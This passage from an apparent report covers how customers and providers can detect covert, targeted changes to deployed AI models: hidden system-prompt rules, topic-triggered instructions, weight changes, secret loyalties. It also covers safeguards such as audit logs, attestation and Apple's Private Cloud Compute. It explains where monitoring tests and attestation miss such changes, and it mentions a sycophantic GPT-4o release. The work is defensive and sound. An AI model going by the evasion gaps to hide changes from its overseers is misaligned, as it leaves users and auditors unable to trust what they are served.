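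How easily these tests detect a change limited to one topic depends largely on how the insider made it. Changing the weights tends to affect answers on all topics. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, their test could detect the change from continuations of Wikipedia articles. When Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations, the logprobs for the letter "x" changed, though the letter was unrelated to those conversations. Narrow changes may not always have such broad effects, since LoRA was much harder to detect, and none of these papers tested a secret loyalty trained to appear only under one condition.

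An instruction about accounting software in the system prompt may also affect answers on other topics, because it is part of the model's input in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol's failures after neutral text was added support this. But no paper tested adding one sentence to an already long system prompt, which could have a much smaller effect. TinyChange contains no system-prompt edits, although Chauvin and colleagues cite the edits to Grok's system prompt as a reason for monitoring.

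If software adds a hidden instruction only when a request mentions accounting, every other request reaches the model unchanged. An investigator who sends "x" every hour for a year will never detect the instruction, however sensitive the test is. No paper tested a rule like this, but the conclusion follows from how the rule works. Test prompts therefore have to cover the topic of concern in words that real users would choose.

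One prompt on the topic among many may not be enough, because Model Equality Testing averages its distance over all the prompts. If only one prompt in 25 is about accounting, the average distance is a twenty-fifth of the distance on that prompt, and noise from the other 24 can easily hide it. Computing a p-value for each prompt and then combining them preserves more of the signal. If the accounting prompt gives 0.001 and the other 24 give 0.5, the Cauchy formula gives about 0.025, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Using only accounting prompts would work even better.

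Once the bank suspects a specific change, counting how often that change appears may work better than any of these tests. A hidden instruction might replace one program's name with another in an otherwise ordinary answer, and a comparison of whole texts could miss that among the other variation in wording.

Telling a 30% rate from a 40% one by counting takes about 350 answers per account. If the API returns logprobs, the bank could need far fewer. It could ask the model to name one accounting program and reply with only the name. The logprob of the name's first token would then be about −1.20 at a 30% rate and −0.92 at a 40% rate, a large gap by the standards of these tests. But a model may recommend differently in a one-word reply than in a normal conversation, so the bank should confirm the result with ordinary questions.

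An alarm from a test does not show the cause, because a routine update, a new type of chip and an insider's edit can all change the outputs in similar ways. Running the test from several accounts also helps narrow down the cause. If the outputs change on every account in the same hour, an official update is the most likely explanation, though a global edit by an insider would look the same. If they change only on the bank's accounts, the bank has a much better reason to ask the provider for its records or for hardware-backed proof of what is running.

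The table covers tests that the investigator runs from an affected account. Its entries about instructions and topic rules are partly inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from two sources | Swapped models, fine-tuning, most quantization, and large differences between two accounts | Occasional substitutions, once it has to tolerate ordinary settings; rules for topics outside its prompts |
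| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a trusted copy of a model with public weights | Swapped models, fine-tuning and drastic hidden instructions, even if they were there from the start | Most 8-bit quantization; mild instructions; topic rules outside its prompts; any change to a model without public weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Logprobs, and a baseline from before the change | Very small changes to the weights, and probably many instructions added to every request | Many LoRA changes; anything older than the baseline; topic rules that its prompt doesn't trigger |
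| B3IT | Text at a very low temperature, and a baseline from before the change | Small changes to the weights, and probably many instructions added to every request | Anything older than the baseline; endpoints that hide the first token; topic rules that its prompts don't trigger |
| Reseller test with five choice prompts | Text from the suspect service and from a trusted one | Swapped models, and many changes to system prompts or settings | A change that the trusted service shares; topic rules, unless the investigator writes new prompts |

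## What a provider can do so that a targeted change leaves evidence

If a customer's tests suggest a problem, usually only the provider can find the cause, and only if it was already keeping the right records. Most helpful measures are ordinary and fairly cheap. Apple has tried something more ambitious, a service designed so that nobody can single out one user.

### Approvals, records and tests

The simplest measure is to require a second person's approval for every change to the serving layer. After users found Grok's instruction about misinformation in February 2025, Babuschkin wished the employee had asked for confirmation first and blamed a newcomer's unfamiliarity with xAI's culture, VentureBeat reported. By May, xAI had a review process, but someone bypassed it. Telling staff to ask is therefore not enough, and the servers should reject any instruction without a second person's digital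 signature.

The second person to review a change needs to see whom it affects as well as its text, because a line that looks innocent can be suspicious if it applies to only a few users. Reviewers missed the subtle bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but they don't need technical insight to question a rule that names a bank.

For each rule, the provider should permanently record the text, the accounts or topics it applies to, who wrote and approved it, the reason, and when it started and ended. Expired rules matter as much as current ones, because an insider may delete a rule once the bank has chosen its supplier. Staff should be able to search the records by customer, so they can quickly list every rule that applied to the bank on 3 March.

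The people who edit the rules shouldn't be able to rewrite these records. One safeguard is to include in each record a hash of the record before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Someone who deletes a rule from March would have to recompute every later hash, and the new ones wouldn't match any copy saved in April. A provider could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

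A provider can test for targeting much more precisely than its customers can, because it can compare the text the model reads instead of collecting hundreds of randomly varying answers. Its staff can send the same question through the bank's settings and the standard ones, then compare the two assembled texts line by line. A single comparison would reveal an extra sentence. Running this test daily for each region and large customer would require few resources, although a rule limited to one topic would appear only if a test question covered that topic.

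The system might handle test requests differently from real ones, as Volkswagen's cars ran differently during emissions tests, so the provider should also check real traffic. Its software could record a hash of the instructions it adds to each request, leaving out the user's words and details that vary, such as the date. Suppose a service has 40 approved sets of instructions and handles 100 million requests a day. If a 41st hash appears in 600 requests, all from one bank, staff have found the change without reading any conversations. Someone outside the team that runs the serving layer should count the hashes.

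Customers also need a notice when the provider reroutes or restricts their requests. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a system, launched in October, that lets a platform selling access to Claude identify which of its customers sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict one of those customers instead of the whole platform, and a beta feature notifies the platform when a restriction begins and ends. These notices give the platform a dated record of official restrictions on particular customers, but they don't cover edits to a system prompt.

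Finally, employees need a safe way to report what they see, since Uber's Greyball stayed secret until staff talked. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and xAI an F for governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns company structure. A good written policy isn't enough. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about their employer.

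### What Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have promised

| Company | Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026: test every change to Claude Code's system prompt, use new tools to audit changes, and gradually roll out any that might make Claude less capable | Dated versions of the apps' core prompt | Whether staff run the tests; which other prompts are in use |
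| OpenAI | February 2026: show the answering model's name in API logs, and a notice in Codex, when it reroutes a request | The name in their own logs | Whether the name is right; changes that keep the same model |
| xAI | May 2025: publish Grok's prompts, prevent unreviewed edits, and have a team on duty around the clock | The prompts that xAI publishes | Whether those prompts are complete; whether reviews take place |

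Anthropic made its commitments after three changes made Claude Code worse, and the tests are designed to catch drops in quality. They would probably catch an instruction that makes Claude a worse programmer, but they could easily miss one that makes it recommend a particular company's database. The audit tools may be more useful against an insider, but Anthropic has said only that they make prompt changes easier to review. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, which should help them notice global changes but not a rule that applies to only one customer.

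OpenAI wrote its commitment for GPT-5.3-Codex, and may handle newer models differently.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments. The main examples are pledges to pause development, which have little to do with system prompts. Still, a customer who depends on any of these measures should get it written into the contract.

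### Why a published system prompt may not be the one a user gets

A company can publish one prompt and serve another, by accident or on purpose. In July 2025, two months after promising to publish Grok's prompts, xAI explained a series of antisemitic posts by quoting an instruction that told Grok it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. A provider could also leave out an instruction that affects only one customer, such as a bank.

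It is unclear which companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI did, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. xAI may have stopped by then, or the two sources may have applied different standards. Anthropic's published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which are part of the model's input.

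Customers who write their own system prompt through an API may not control all of the model's input either. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, although the request didn't contain it. GPT-5 also gave the right date when he supplied a system prompt. OpenAI was evidently adding its own text, probably for harmless reasons.

Asking the model to recite its prompt is an unreliable check. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, for its prompt, and it replied that it couldn't show it. Willison later added that the app might have been failing to display some of the text, so what looked like deliberate secrecy may have been a display fault. Grok might also have been searching the web and finding the prompt of the ordinary version. So if a bank extracts a prompt identical to the published one, the model may have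 simply looked it up.

Regulators may get better access. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. But the company still chooses which version to submit, so a regulator would need to compare that version with the one the servers use.

### How Apple keeps a server from knowing whose request it has

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. One of its five design requirements is non-targetability, which means nobody can attack a chosen user without attacking the whole system. Apple writes in *Private Cloud Compute* that "targeting users should require a wide attack that's likely to be detected". The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called this an interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before.

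A request from an iPhone goes through these steps:

1. The phone proves to Apple's identity service that it may use PCC, and gets a long-lived pass. Apple signs the pass without seeing it, so it can't later tell which phone it belongs to.
2. The phone uses the pass to get a batch of tokens, each meant to authorise one request. Apple signs these without seeing them too.
3. When the user asks for something, the phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple's systems get the request without the address.
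4. Apple's load balancer suggests a group of available servers. It knows which model the phone needs but not who is asking, so it can't send a chosen person to a chosen server.
5. Each server supplies an attestation, a statement signed by its security hardware that contains hashes of the software it is running. The phone checks these hashes against a public log of Apple's releases.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. One of them answers and then deletes the request.

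A blind signature lets Apple sign a number without seeing it. As a small example, suppose Apple's public numbers are 33 and 3, and its secret number is 7. To sign a number, Apple raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. To get a signature on 5 without revealing it, the phone picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. Apple signs the 7 and returns 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is what Apple would have produced by signing 5. Anyone can verify the signature with the public numbers, because 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

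Suppose an attacker defeats the hardware protections on ten of 1,000 servers. If requests are spread evenly, those ten handle about 1% of a bank's requests and about 1% of everyone else's. To reach half of the bank's requests, the attacker needs about half of the servers, which also handle about half of everyone else's requests. Researchers, rivals and ordinary users can then all encounter a change meant only for the bank.

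This also makes outside testing more useful. If the service can't distinguish an auditor from the bank, a clean result on the auditor's account is evidence about the bank's account too, though the test may miss rules that depend on the content of a request.

Apple also left out remote login, so its staff can't connect to a running server and add an instruction. To add one, they have to release new software, which phones won't use unless it is in the log. Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of listing it. Researchers may find a bad release months late, but nobody can remove it from the log without leaving evidence.

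### The extension to Google Cloud, and what researchers found

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the five requirements remain the same and that Apple's devices will trust only software the company has approved. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware it uses. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so a dishonest manufacturer shouldn't be able to fake it alone. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

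Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed parts of it, including the public log and the relay that hides users' addresses.

Outside researchers have found that Apple's system mostly follows its published design, with some gaps. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple devices and confirmed that it uses the official protocol. But they could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and could combine one device's pass with another device's tokens, although Apple's documentation said the servers checked that the two belonged together. The servers also didn't check the pass's signature, even though the published source code includes that check. In response, Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

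These gaps don't let anyone target a bank, but they show that a service can differ from its documentation without users noticing. A more relevant weakness in the design is that the phone sends its long-lived pass to the server inside the encrypted request, so software on the server could recognise a returning device without knowing whose it is. An insider would still have to put a rule that does this into a listed release.

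Inspecting a release is hard because Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, and its builds aren't reproducible, meaning that outsiders can't compile the source and get exactly the program Apple runs. But Apple pays people who find flaws in PCC, with rewards ranging from $50,000 to $1 million when SecurityWeek described them.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested what such checks can miss. They built a small imitation of PCC on their own computers, with two programs that process photographs. Both programs were in the log, passed attestation, and returned identical files for all 27 test photos. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes per photo, enough to reconstruct a small version of the picture, and was at most about two milliseconds slower. When the researchers removed that program from the log, the client rejected it, so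 the checks were working as designed. The experiment shows that attestation can identify a program without revealing what the program does with users' data. It isn't evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photos.

### Why everyone must see the same log

A public log can fail if its operator shows different copies to different people. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, must address this problem. When someone visits a bank's website, their browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. A company that issues certificates might give one to an impostor by mistake. The logs let the bank search for certificates in its name and find the false one.

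The log's operator combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator then signs the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing, because each round halves the number of hashes.

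In a split view, a dishonest operator shows some people a different version of a log that everyone is supposed to share. Suppose the operator gives the bank's devices a log that includes an altered release and gives researchers one that doesn't. All the proofs in both versions are valid. The bank's devices accept the release because it is listed, and the researchers inspect every release they can see and find nothing wrong.

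The bank can expose this by comparing its root with an outsider's. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same log at the same length, at least one version of the log is false, and the signatures prove that the operator produced both. One mismatch is enough, whereas comparing a model's answers takes hundreds of samples. But the bank has to take part, because outsiders who compare only with each other will always find that their roots match. If the false log goes to a region with 1% of devices, two randomly chosen devices have about a 2% chance of having different roots, and checking about 150 such pairs gives a 95% chance of finding a mismatch.

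Even Certificate Transparency relies partly on trust. A log's operator signs a promise to include each certificate it accepts, but Sachde points out that browsers don't check that every promise is kept. Instead, they require promises from two logs, which makes cheating harder unless the operators collude.

AI providers can reduce the risk by letting someone else run the log. Tinfoil (2025), a company that hosts AI models, records its releases in a public log managed by Sigstore, a separate project. If a provider publishes a simpler record, such as a list of its system prompts, the bank should compare its copy with those of other customers, because a web page can also show different text to different visitors.

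### What a listed program can still do

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to protect personal data, and it doesn't guarantee everyone equally good or unbiased answers. Non-targetability stops an insider from secretly giving one customer a different program, but the same program can still treat people differently. For example, it could favour a supplier whenever a request mentions a certain bank, and every phone would accept the program as long as it was in the log.

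The log would at least preserve the evidence. An investigator who suspects such a rule can search the release for the bank's name, and if they find it, Apple can't deny having shipped it. Such a search works for instructions and ordinary code. A loyalty trained into the model's weights is much harder to find, because a hash proves only that everyone is using the same weights.

Most business services also have to know who each customer is so they can send a bill. A provider could still use attestation to show that all customers get the same basic software, and put each customer's exceptions in a signed list that the customer can read. The bank would then have a short list to check instead of an entire system.

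### What these measures cost

Providers have good reasons to keep some safety rules secret, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon could study published filters to find a way through. A provider can instead publish a hash of each secret rule and show the text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can confirm that the text matches the hash and that the rule doesn't single out a customer for improper reasons. Everyone else can see when the rule changed, but not what it says.

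Approvals and tests also slow down urgent fixes. If OpenAI had spent a week testing its emergency edit to GPT-4o, millions of people would have kept getting the overly flattering version. Anthropic's new controls add a similar delay through "soak periods", in which staff watch a change for a while before extending it to more users. Providers need a faster route for emergencies, but an insider could use it to make a covert change. A second person should therefore still approve each use, and someone outside the team should review it the next day.

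Privacy protections can make complaints harder to investigate. Apple's PCC deletes each request after answering it and has no general-purpose logging, so if a user reports a strange answer, Apple has no stored conversation to examine. By contrast, Anthropic now requires 30-day retention of customers' data for its most capable models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, unless it agrees otherwise. That helps if a user complains quickly, but in the earlier example the staff needed 36 days to notice a change affecting 1% of users, and the first conversations would be gone by then. A provider could keep hashes of its instructions for years, because they contain nothing a user wrote.

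### What to ask a provider

A customer should ask these questions before signing a contract and at regular intervals afterward. Routine questions are less likely to alert an insider than a sudden question about one odd answer. The customer should send them to the provider's security or compliance staff, not to the engineers who run the service.

| Question | What a satisfactory answer would contain |
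|---|---|
| Which instructions, filters and routing rules applied to our accounts last year? | A dated list that includes expired rules and product trials. Secret safety rules can appear as hashes if an auditor has read them. |
| Which of these did most other customers not have? | The reason for each one and the name of whoever requested it, or a signed statement that there were none. |
| Can anyone change these rules alone? | The roles that can make and approve changes, the result of a recent attempt to make one without approval, and the number of emergency changes. |
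| Who can alter the records of changes? | Nobody who can edit the rules. An outside party should hold regular hashes of the records. |
| How do you test what our staff receive? | Frequent comparisons between our real settings and the standard ones, covering the topics we use the model for, with recent results. |
| How will we know if a different model answers? | A notice and a field in the response that our software can save, plus a list of changes that don't trigger either. |
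| What could you reconstruct from an answer we got six weeks ago? | The model version and the exact instructions, even if the conversation itself is gone. |
| Who outside the company has checked this? | A recent audit that covers rules for individual customers, or attestation with a public log and independent observers who compare copies. An audit of data privacy alone isn't enough. |
| How can your employees report a secret change? | A channel outside their own management, protection from retaliation, and contracts that let them go to a regulator. |

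The bank itself can check part of the first answer. One of its administrators can change a harmless setting, such as the language the model replies in, and change it back a week later. If the provider's next list omits the change or gives the wrong dates, the bank shouldn't rely on the list to reveal anything an insider did.
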